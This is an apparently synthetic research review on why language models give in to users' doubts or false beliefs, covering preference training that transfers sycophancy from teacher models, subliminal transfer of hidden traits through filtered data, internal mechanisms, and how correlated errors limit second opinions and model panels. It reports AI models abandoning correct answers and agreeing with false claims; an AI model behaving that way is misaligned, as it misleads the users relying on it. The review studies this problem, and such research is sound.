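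*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the preference stage of training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. A simulated user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", without naming another answer. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before this stage and 32% afterwards.

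To find the cause, the researchers retrained the student model on replies from different pairs of teachers. The table shows some of the results, with the teachers' own rates in brackets. The student started at 12.5%.

| Preferred replies from | Rejected replies from | Student's rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
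| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If model C writes every preferred reply and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels for a reply y is

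ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each teacher would write that reply. The student therefore learns whatever distinguishes the two teachers, including traits that nobody meant to teach. Blank and colleagues approximate this for sycophancy by ln(s_C / s_R), where s_C and s_R are the teachers' sycophancy rates. Across the 15 teacher pairs they tested, this quantity explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. It also fits the contrast between the Qwen and Llama pairs. The Llama teachers are further apart in percentage points, but the larger Qwen model is about 22 times as sycophantic as the smaller one, and its student changed more.

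Larger teachers also tend to be more sycophantic, so the student might be picking up something else that comes with size. The OLMo-2 pair suggests otherwise, because its smaller model is more sycophantic and preferring that model's replies raised the student's rate. However, preferring Qwen3-4B's replies over Qwen3-14B's lowered the student's rate to 6.6%, even though Qwen3-4B is slightly more sycophantic (6.7% against 5.3%). The ratio is a good predictor overall but probably not the whole explanation.

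The effect occurred across model families. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic with either Qwen or Llama teachers. The sycophancy rate of Tülu 3, an assistant built on Meta's Llama, rose from 11.4% to 27.0% with the original Qwen pair, whereas its developers' own preference data had lowered the rate to 7.0%.

OLMo 3's preference data looks harmless. Only 4% of the examples are conversations of more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user makes a factual correction. Another model, acting as judge, found that 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user. When only one of the two replies endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples didn't reduce sycophancy, so a vendor that inspects such data one example at a time would probably miss the problem.

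All of these increases occurred when the user objected without naming an alternative answer. When the user insisted on a particular wrong answer, OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 97.5% of the time before the preference stage and 96.7% after it, so its rate had almost no room to rise. Tülu 3's rate had room to rise but fell from 71.4% to 59.7% with the Qwen pair. The study therefore shows that models can pass on a readiness to drop a correct answer when a user doubts it, but not that they pass on a tendency to give in to a stated falsehood. This matters when users seek a second opinion, because two models that drop the same correct answer may give different wrong ones, and the user could notice.

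The averages also don't show whether the student gives way on the same questions as its teacher. If OLMo 3's failures were independent of Qwen3-32B's, the preference stage would have raised their joint failure rate from 1.7% to 4.3% only because OLMo 3 fails more often (author's calculation). With the greatest possible overlap, the joint rate would be 13.6%. Blank and colleagues tested 49 models on the same 1,000 questions, so comparing the questions each student and its teacher failed would settle this.

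### Why subliminal learning is a different case

Neutral-looking data can carry other traits too. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, researchers make a teacher model favour owls and then have it write sequences of numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a student model on the rest, and the student often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues concluded this works only when teacher and student start from the same base model. Their mathematical explanation is that copying the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher in other respects.

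If distilling number sequences could transfer traits only between models with a shared origin, it couldn't spread them between vendors whose models have different origins. Later results mostly support a weaker version of this rule. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a Qwen teacher's unrelated answers improved letter counting in a Qwen student but not in a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models.

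*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many more combinations with small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students came to favour the target animal more than every control student did. Among these students, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, only 14% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 2.5 points. The preference can therefore transfer without a shared starting model, but the effect is much rarer and weaker.

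The advantage disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word rather than from finished text. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models using this method. A developer can get these probabilities from another developer's downloadable model but not from a rival's finished replies, so the method matters less for distillation between closed commercial assistants.

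In Blank and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy passed between model families more readily than a preference for owls does through number sequences. This may be because ordinary replies hold more information than numbers. Feng and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answered everyday instructions, and the preference passed to other model families even after filtering. Follow-up work attributed this to subtle traces in the wording. Qwen's replies could carry similar traces, although nobody has identified what in them makes a student model sycophantic.

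### Similar internal processing

Models could also fail alike because they process a user's claim in the same way. A language model contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads, small components that move information from one part of the text to another. Researchers can measure what a head contributes, switch it off and see how the answer changes.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, did this for 12 open-weight models from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and Microsoft. One ranking listed the heads whose output differed most between true and false statements on their own. Another listed those whose output differed most between users with correct and incorrect beliefs. Within each model, the tops of the two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. Pandey concludes that the models register a user's error with the same heads they use for any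 false statement, and then agree anyway. ("Register" here means only that a measurable signal is present.)

Silencing the shared heads in Google's small Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%). The heads seem to help the model avoid sycophancy. Silencing the shared heads in models with 70 billion parameters didn't have this effect, probably because other components take over. Other interventions on the same signal still changed how often these larger models agreed with the user.

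Different heads appear to carry the user's opinion. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on each question twice, first without a user opinion and then with a wrong one. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second to see which heads restored the correct answer. Some of the heads that did so act several layers before the model retrieves its answer. Silencing these heads made the models much less sycophantic, the opposite of what happened with Pandey's heads. Chen and colleagues argue that Pandey's method, which contrasts correct with incorrect opinions, probably picks out truthfulness rather than opinion. Both findings can be true if one set of heads represents that a claim is false and another represents what the user wants to hear.

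Chen and colleagues also compared different kinds of pressure in Llama. Eight of the ten most important opinion heads stayed the same when the opinion came in a second turn, or when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. When the user only expressed doubt, four of the ten stayed the same, and some of the new heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. This fits Huang and Zhang's finding that a model's sycophancy under stated opinions doesn't predict its sycophancy under challenges that name no answer. The difference in heads may also explain why Blank and colleagues' preference data affected only one of these two kinds of sycophancy.

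According to Baez and colleagues, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) could turn genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise up or down independently inside a model. Baez and colleagues found that the internal directions that increase factual and opinion sycophancy were closely aligned in Gemma (a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical) but nearly unrelated in Llama (−0.11). In Llama, adjusting the two separately cut opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined adjustment. A correction that works on one vendor's model may therefore need changes before it works on another's.

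### Similar mechanisms can fail on different items

Pandey compares two tasks within each model, but doesn't match heads in Gemma with heads in Llama or compare the claims on which the two models give in.

Two assistants with identical mechanisms for sycophancy could still fail on different claims. Suppose each agrees with a false claim when its internal signal that the claim is false is too weak to outweigh its tendency to agree, and each has too weak a signal on 20% of false claims. These could be the same claims for both assistants or entirely different ones, depending on how well each model learned each fact, and so partly on its training text.

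Two of Meta's models behave very differently although their mechanism is much the same. Llama-3.3-70B has the same pretrained weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer preference training. In Pandey's test, the sycophancy rate fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the proportion of shared heads fell only from 79% to 71%. The newer model can therefore repeat at most 9% of the older one's failures.

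Models from different developers are also often broadly similar internally. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how much attention models give to each piece of a text. Models with different developers, training data and tokenizers agreed at 0.76 on average, only slightly less than models from different developers with the same architecture (0.79). This similarity is too general to predict which users two assistants will wrongly agree with.

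### An experiment to separate the causes

Existing comparisons of commercial models can't separate these causes, because any two assistants may share text, teacher models and architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests shared data, preference training and architecture as explanations for correlated forecasting errors, but doesn't test which of them is responsible. Pandey argues that no single lab's data can explain the pattern across five labs, but those labs may have used overlapping web text.

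Researchers could separate the causes by training small models from scratch, using two text collections with little in common. One pair is FineWeb, which comes from Common Crawl, and Common Corpus, which draws on sources beyond web crawls. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that the collection shares less than 2% of pages with FineWeb's top 1,000 domains. The researchers would plant some invented false claims in one collection, some in the other, some in both and some in neither. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows that one pretraining run can hold several such experiments, which would reduce the number of runs needed.

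Two runs on each collection, with different random starting weights, would give four base models. Preference training would then produce three assistants from each base model, one using Qwen teachers, one using Llama teachers and one using human-written replies. Two of Blank and colleagues' teacher pairs would suit, because they left the student with similar sycophancy rates (24.5% for a Qwen pair and 22.2% for a Llama pair). The 12 assistants would form 66 pairs to compare claim by claim, and each cause should produce extra overlap in a different set of those pairs.

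| Cause | Pairs that overlap more | Claims on which they overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Shared text | Trained on the same collection | Planted claims, even when the user states no belief |
| Distillation | Trained with the same teachers | Claims that both models answer correctly until a user objects |
| Similar mechanisms | Any pair, including those with different text and teachers | Claims that weaken the same internal signal in both models |

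The last row is the hardest to test because researchers can't assign a mechanism to a model as they can assign text or a teacher. Hard claims would also produce overlap in every pair. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could measure each model's falsehood signal on every claim and strengthen it in one model of a pair. If weak signals cause the overlap, that model should stop failing on the claims that both models got wrong. If it keeps failing, the cause is probably something else about the claims.

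The test should include users who name a wrong answer and users who only express doubt, since studies of training and of model internals both suggest that these two kinds of pressure work differently. An easier first step would be to run it on the models that Chang and colleagues already released, which cover 25 versions of the training data with three pretraining runs each. That would show how much shared text matters for sycophancy, but not how much shared teacher models do.

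## How much a second model or a panel of models adds

Several teams have measured how many of one model's mistakes a second model or a larger panel catches. None of their tests put the models under user pressure, so the results don't show how often different models give in to the same user.

### Pairs from different families

Gorbett and colleagues tested the obvious advice to choose a second model from another vendor, using 15 open-weight models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J) with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models judged the same claims from five datasets, which included short statements of fact, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and claims about whether a film review was positive. The main measure was the joint failure rate, here the share of false claims that both models accepted.

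The comparison of families uses probes rather than the models' answers. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers followed each claim with a question asking whether it was true, then "Yes" or "No", and recorded the activations. They trained each probe on labelled examples to distinguish the activations for true claims from those for false ones. One kind, the mass-mean probe, uses the difference between the average activations for the two groups, and the other is an ordinary logistic regression.

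| Probe | Pair of models | Error correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Choosing the second model from another family lowers the correlation with both probes but barely changes the joint failure rate, which rises slightly with the logistic probe. This is partly because two of the five families contain only one model each, and those two models, which are less accurate than average, appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, the joint failure rate with the logistic probe is 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With the mass-mean probe, it is still lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), but that difference disappears when the comparison includes only models of similar size.

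Accuracy can also matter more than correlation, as in the first worked example. If two models each accept 21% of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.36, both accept 10.4%. Lowering the correlation to 0.30 reduces this to 9.4%. That is roughly the effect of using models from different families, as measured with the mass-mean probe after excluding the two families with only one model. Lowering each model's error rate to 18% instead reduces it to 8.6%. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models a user picks matters much more than whether they share a family.

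Chat answers might behave differently. Gorbett and colleagues also measured each model's own probability of answering "Yes", and the models said yes so readily that pairs jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims. After the researchers adjusted the threshold so that the models said yes as often as the mass-mean probes did, pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The correlations were similar (0.25 and 0.28), so the probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. This test is still very different from a conversation with an assistant, because it measures only a one-word answer with reasoning switched off.

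The most useful number for someone seeking a second opinion is the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing:

share exposed = 1 − joint failure rate / min(p₁, p₂)

With either probe, a second reader caught about 40% of the errors on average, but it repeated more than half without flagging them.

### Contradictory claims as a check

Finding shared errors normally requires an answer key, which a user doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without one by pairing each claim with its opposite. For example, a model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, and a user can tell this without knowing which statement is false.

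Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. If both also accept the true statement in six of the ten, the check proves a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true statement. The worst case is a shared flip, the researchers' term for both models accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one, because their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth.

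The check catches more shared errors when the models contradict themselves more often. It caught 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset, but much of that came from the models' tendency to say yes to everything. With that tendency removed, it caught 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both statements of each pair, it caught as little as 5% on one dataset, because those probes rarely contradict themselves. Making a model more consistent can therefore hide its shared errors from this check without correcting them.

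Capitulation would probably often look like a shared flip. An assistant that has adopted a user's belief that antibiotics cure influenza has little reason to accept the opposite claim in the same conversation, and two assistants that have both adopted it would pass the check together. (Gorbett and colleagues didn't test this.)

They also tried to pick out the false claims among those that two models agreed on. A classifier trained on both models' activations did this fairly well for familiar kinds of claim. Of the 10% of agreed claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of agreed claims chosen at random. But a classifier trained only on the better model's activations did slightly better, so adding the other model's activations didn't help.

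### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and a model counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

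Kohli measured the panel's independence with a formula from survey statistics. Suppose that each judge's errors have the same variance v and that any two judges' errors correlate at φ (the same quantity as ρ earlier). The average of k judges' errors then has variance v·(1 + (k−1)φ)/k, while the average for n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

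n = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

The average correlation (φ) in Kohli's panel was 0.391, so its nine judges carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. The following table applies the formula to other panels.

| Correlation between judges | Three judges | Five judges | Nine judges | Unlimited judges |
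|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The effective number of votes measures how much averaging reduces the noise in a panel's errors. It doesn't directly measure how accurate the majority will be, so Kohli also compared the panel's majority with its best member and with a simulation of nine independent judges. The simulated judges had the same error patterns as the real ones, including higher error rates on sentences that people found ambiguous. MNLI is the main test, and SNLI is a similar one. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two replies.

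| Test | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Condorcet's theorem predicts large gains from nine competent judges, as the last column shows. The real panel did practically no better than its best member on MNLI and did worse on the other three tests. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, since Kohli needed the answer key to identify the best judge. A user who doesn't know which judge is best might still prefer the panel to a judge picked at random.

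Weighting judges' votes by their accuracy, or using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the results slightly worse on MNLI, raising the correlation to 0.456 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Using judges from different vendors didn't help much either. Two judges from the same vendor correlated at about 0.44 and two from different vendors at 0.39, a gap about as small as the ones Chen found. The three most correlated pairs all came from different vendors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at only 0.16 with Meta's Llama 4 Scout. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the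 best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

People seem to be more independent than models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes on the three sentence tests. But the ten labels are drawn at random from the 100 labels for each item, not taken from a real panel of ten people. The correct answer is whatever most of those 100 people chose, so people as a group can never be wrong. On a popular misconception, such as the belief that antibiotics cure influenza, ordinary people's errors could be as strongly correlated as models' errors.

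### Whether ambiguous labels inflate the result

Many of these sentence pairs have no clear answer. People may reasonably disagree about whether "a man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies that an audience is watching. If nine models all choose a reading that 40 of 100 people also chose, the test counts nine identical errors, although that reading is not an obvious mistake.

This happens in Kohli's data. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer.

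Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a vote among annotators, they were worth even less than on the ambiguous sentences. RewardBench is probably the better guide to factual claims, which usually have a right answer.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compares 32 judges with the full spread of human opinion instead of a single correct label, using the same three kinds of sentence test. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a right-or-wrong score treats the second and third labels as the same error, even though three times as many people chose the second.

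| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, counting answers as right or wrong | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| People needed to match the panel's accuracy in estimating the spread of opinion | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| People needed to match the variety of the panel's deviations from that spread | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A right-or-wrong score therefore hides some of the variety in a panel. But even on the most generous measure, 32 models are worth fewer than seven people. Li and colleagues project that doubling the panel to 64 would raise the figure in the middle row by at most about 0.1.

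Kohli found that differences in item difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, account for only 6.8% of the gap between the real MNLI panel and independent judges, or 13.5% when the items are divided more finely. However, human disagreement may be a poor measure of what models find hard, so some of the remaining correlation could still come from items that are difficult only for models.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

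The effective number of votes depends only on correlations between pairs of models, which Chen argues are the wrong thing to measure for a large panel. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by routing each question to a single model, must fail when every model is wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the all-wrong rate.

Pairwise correlations can't determine the all-wrong rate, as Chen proves with an example of three models. Suppose each model is wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter of them, exactly as they would be if they failed independently. The correlation between every pair is then zero. But two very different patterns fit this description:

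| Share of questions | Models that are wrong, first pattern | Models that are wrong, second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | A only |
| 25% | A and B | B only |
| 25% | A and C | C only |
| 25% | B and C | A, B and C |

In the first pattern, at least one model is always right, while in the second all three are wrong on 25% of questions. But a majority vote fails on 75% of questions in the first pattern and only 25% in the second. A low all-wrong rate therefore means that at least one model is usually right, but the majority can still often be wrong.

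The same uncertainty affects the example from the first section, in which each assistant accepts 20% of false claims and any two both accept 8.8%. If a third assistant with the same rates is added, all three might accept anywhere from none of the claims to 8.8% of them, and a majority could accept anywhere from 8.8% to 26.4% (author's calculation). A majority vote could therefore fail less than half as often as a single assistant, or more often than one, and the user can't tell which from the pairwise rates alone.

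Chen measured the all-wrong rate directly with 67 models from 21 providers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems without answer options, every model failed on 17 of the 330 problems that all of them had answered, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A perfect way of choosing between the 67 answers would therefore have scored at most 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. The all-wrong rate was 4.4% (13 of 298) on a harder set of mathematics problems and 7.9% (5 of 63) on programming problems given to 18 models. Some of the mathematics failures could be mistakes in the answer key or the automatic marking, as Bradley found with questions that every model missed.

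A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicts an all-wrong rate of only 2.1% on MATH-500. The observed rate is about 2.5 times higher. Chen's explanation is that a few questions defeat every model at once, whatever happens on the rest. If a share π of questions does this, and on the others each model fails independently with probability a, then for m models

all-wrong rate = π + (1 − π)·aᵐ

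Suppose all models get the same 5% of questions wrong (π), and each independently gets 20% of the rest wrong (a). Two models are then both wrong on 8.8% of questions, three are all wrong on 5.8%, and five on 5.03%. Adding more models makes almost no difference, because the rate can't fall below 5%. Testing only two models can't show whether their shared failures come from a core of questions that every model gets wrong or from a milder tendency to fail together, so Chen recommends measuring how often all the models are wrong on a sample of real questions.

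The equivalent of π for sycophancy would be the share of false claims that every assistant accepts when a user asserts them. Nobody has measured it on a large panel. It might be near zero for simple facts, which models in the scripted experiments almost always defended, and much higher for doubtful assumptions about a user's personal life.

### Confident errors shared between vendors

Users sometimes test an answer by asking the same assistant again. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, by Kaihua Ding, shows that getting the same answer again can be weak evidence that it is correct. GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions with four options, 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers to a question were the same, and in 48% of those cases the repeated answer was wrong.

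A model from another vendor is a better test, but it often repeats the same confident error. Besides the comparison with Claude Haiku described earlier, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with two larger Claude models on 46 questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed (71%), compared with the 38% expected from their habits of choosing particular letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12 (50%), compared with an expected 27%, a difference that could be chance. The models gave these shared wrong answers consistently, typically in well over two thirds of their attempts.

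Ding also reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48% to 63% of the questions. That is at most 29 of the 46, so at least a third of the answers GPT-4.1 shared with Haiku or Sonnet were wrong (author's calculation). The questions are much harder than most that users ask, and the sample is tiny. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, since all four models missed six of them and all chose the same option on one of those six. Still, models from two vendors can quite often agree on a wrong answer while both appear certain.

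### Where panels do help

The best-known evidence for panels comes from Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They replaced GPT-4, then the usual grader of other models' answers, with three smaller models from different vendors: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The judges saw a question, a correct reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was right. The table shows how well their decisions matched human annotators', measured by Cohen's kappa on three sets of questions.

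| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at less than a seventh of the cost. Its errors were also spread more evenly across the models it graded. Individual judges, by contrast, tended to overrate their own vendor's model, the kind of inflation Kim and colleagues measured.

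This fits Kohli's results better than it first appears. The panel beat its own best member by only 0.014 and 0.004 on the first two sets, and on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than Haiku alone. Much of its advantage over GPT-4 came from GPT-4 being a surprisingly poor judge of this task. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its score on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel mainly protects against relying on one judge that happens to be bad at the task, which is valuable when nobody knows in advance which judge that will be.

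Newer results are also mixed. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) found that a jury of four models of different sizes was better overall than any one of them at choosing which agent should handle a task. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three reached 89.61% accuracy and the best single judge 89.55%. When the judges debated, they were less accurate than the strongest of them had been alone.

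Combining different models helps most when they are about equally accurate. Chen tested all 455 possible trios from 15 models. A majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro, and 2 points less accurate on easier tests, because weak models outvoted strong ones. But among six models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three answers from the best one. The errors of different models correlated at 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model. On mathematics the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant, so the effect is plausible but small.

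Choosing models for their different failures can also work better than choosing the most accurate ones. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and looked for the best replacements for one or two of them. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and 25% to 56% larger in effective size. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, and the judges they replaced ranked between first and sixth. The strong judges had been duplicating each other. (With thousands of possible panels to choose from, some of this gain is probably luck.)

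An ordinary user can't repeat this exercise, because it requires a large set of questions with known answers. A company that uses several assistants to check each other could repeat it, if its test questions resemble the ones its users ask.

### What disagreement reveals

Disagreement between models is strong evidence that something needs checking, but agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) makes this point about software translated by language models. The first hidden mistake in the translation was discovered when a second model, tried only because it was cheaper, gave a different result for one piece of code. The asymmetry doesn't depend on how correlated the models are, because if two assistants contradict each other about a question with one right answer, at least one must be wrong, even if they agree on almost everything else.

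Answers are also more likely to be wrong when judges disagree. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same label, it was correct 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority label when any of them differed. Unanimity would be far more informative if the judges were independent, since about 0.02% of their unanimous labels would be wrong instead of 9.1%.

A second model can help without giving its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did for 12 of 15 model pairs. It is most useful when the first model is confidently wrong, because that model's own uncertainty is then too low to signal the error.

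The whole benefit of a second opinion comes from resolving disagreements correctly. In the example with two assistants that each accept 20% of false claims, both accept 8.8% and they disagree on another 22.4%. A user who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin ends up believing 8.8% plus half of 22.4%, or 20% of the false claims, the same as with one assistant. A user who correctly settles every disagreement by looking up the answer believes only 8.8%.

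Choosing which model to trust on a given question is hard to automate. Chen tried four routers, programs that predict from a question which of 15 models will answer it best. Perfect choices would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but none of the routers reliably achieved any of this gain. One router, GPT-5-mini, had a description of every model's strengths but chose the same model for every question. A user has one advantage over the routers, which never saw the competing answers. The user can read both assistants' reasons and check them against an outside source, such as a medical reference on whether antibiotics work against viruses.

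## How the wording and context of a check affect the second model

When a user checks one assistant's answer with a second assistant, how the user asks can change the second answer. Suppose the first assistant has agreed that antibiotics cure influenza. The user could check this with another vendor's assistant in three ways.

| Check | What the user sends | What could make the second assistant repeat the error |
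|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | In a new conversation: "Do antibiotics cure influenza?" | A misconception that both models learned, or a claim that is hard for both |
| Belief attached | In a new conversation: "I'm sure antibiotics cure influenza. Do they?" | The same, plus deference to the user |
| Whole conversation | The entire earlier exchange, followed by "Do antibiotics cure influenza?" | All of the above, plus the first assistant's answer and arguments |

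A neutral question shows the second model neither the user's belief nor the first model's answer. The two answers can still be correlated, but the first can't influence the second. If the user includes a mistaken belief, both models have the same wrong answer to adopt. If the user pastes in the conversation, the second model can also copy a random mistake by the first that a neutral question would probably not have reproduced.

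### Questions, statements and tags

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) compared questions with statements of the same view in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each one into ten statements of varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 prompts, and two of these models graded the replies for sycophancy. Questions scored close to zero, and statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. Statements beginning "I am convinced that…" scored higher than those beginning "I believe that…", which scored higher than plain statements.

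Part of this gap follows from the definition of sycophancy, since a reply can hardly flatter a view that the user hasn't expressed. Dubois and colleagues tried several remedies on the statements and found that hiding the user's belief worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. On their statistical model's scale, where lower means less sycophantic, replies scored 1.13 with no remedy and 0.51 with that instruction. They scored 0.16 when the model first rephrased the statement as a question, and −0.55 when a separate model did the rephrasing and passed on only the question.

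GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models (0.90), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−0.24) and GPT-5 (−0.66). The gap between OpenAI's two models was therefore larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude.

Sounding sure doesn't always produce more agreement, however. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models from more than twenty vendors on 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take. Each model could answer only yes or no, and Parikh asked about both options in every decision, so that a model's own preference would cancel out. The table shows how often five recent models said yes to three versions of the question. (The last two columns are worked out from rounded differences, so they may be off by a point or so.)

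| Model | "Is Luna the better choice?" | "Luna is the better choice, right?" | "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 18% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25% | 4% | 44% |
| Grok 4.7 | 35% | 32% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 50% | 79% |

Of the 106 models in the panel, 103 agreed more when the user added "maybe?" than when the user added "right?", by 27 points on average. The effect of "right?" compared with the neutral question varies more between models. In five of the six main families, all except DeepSeek, the oldest models agreed as much or more when the user added "right?", and the newest agreed less.

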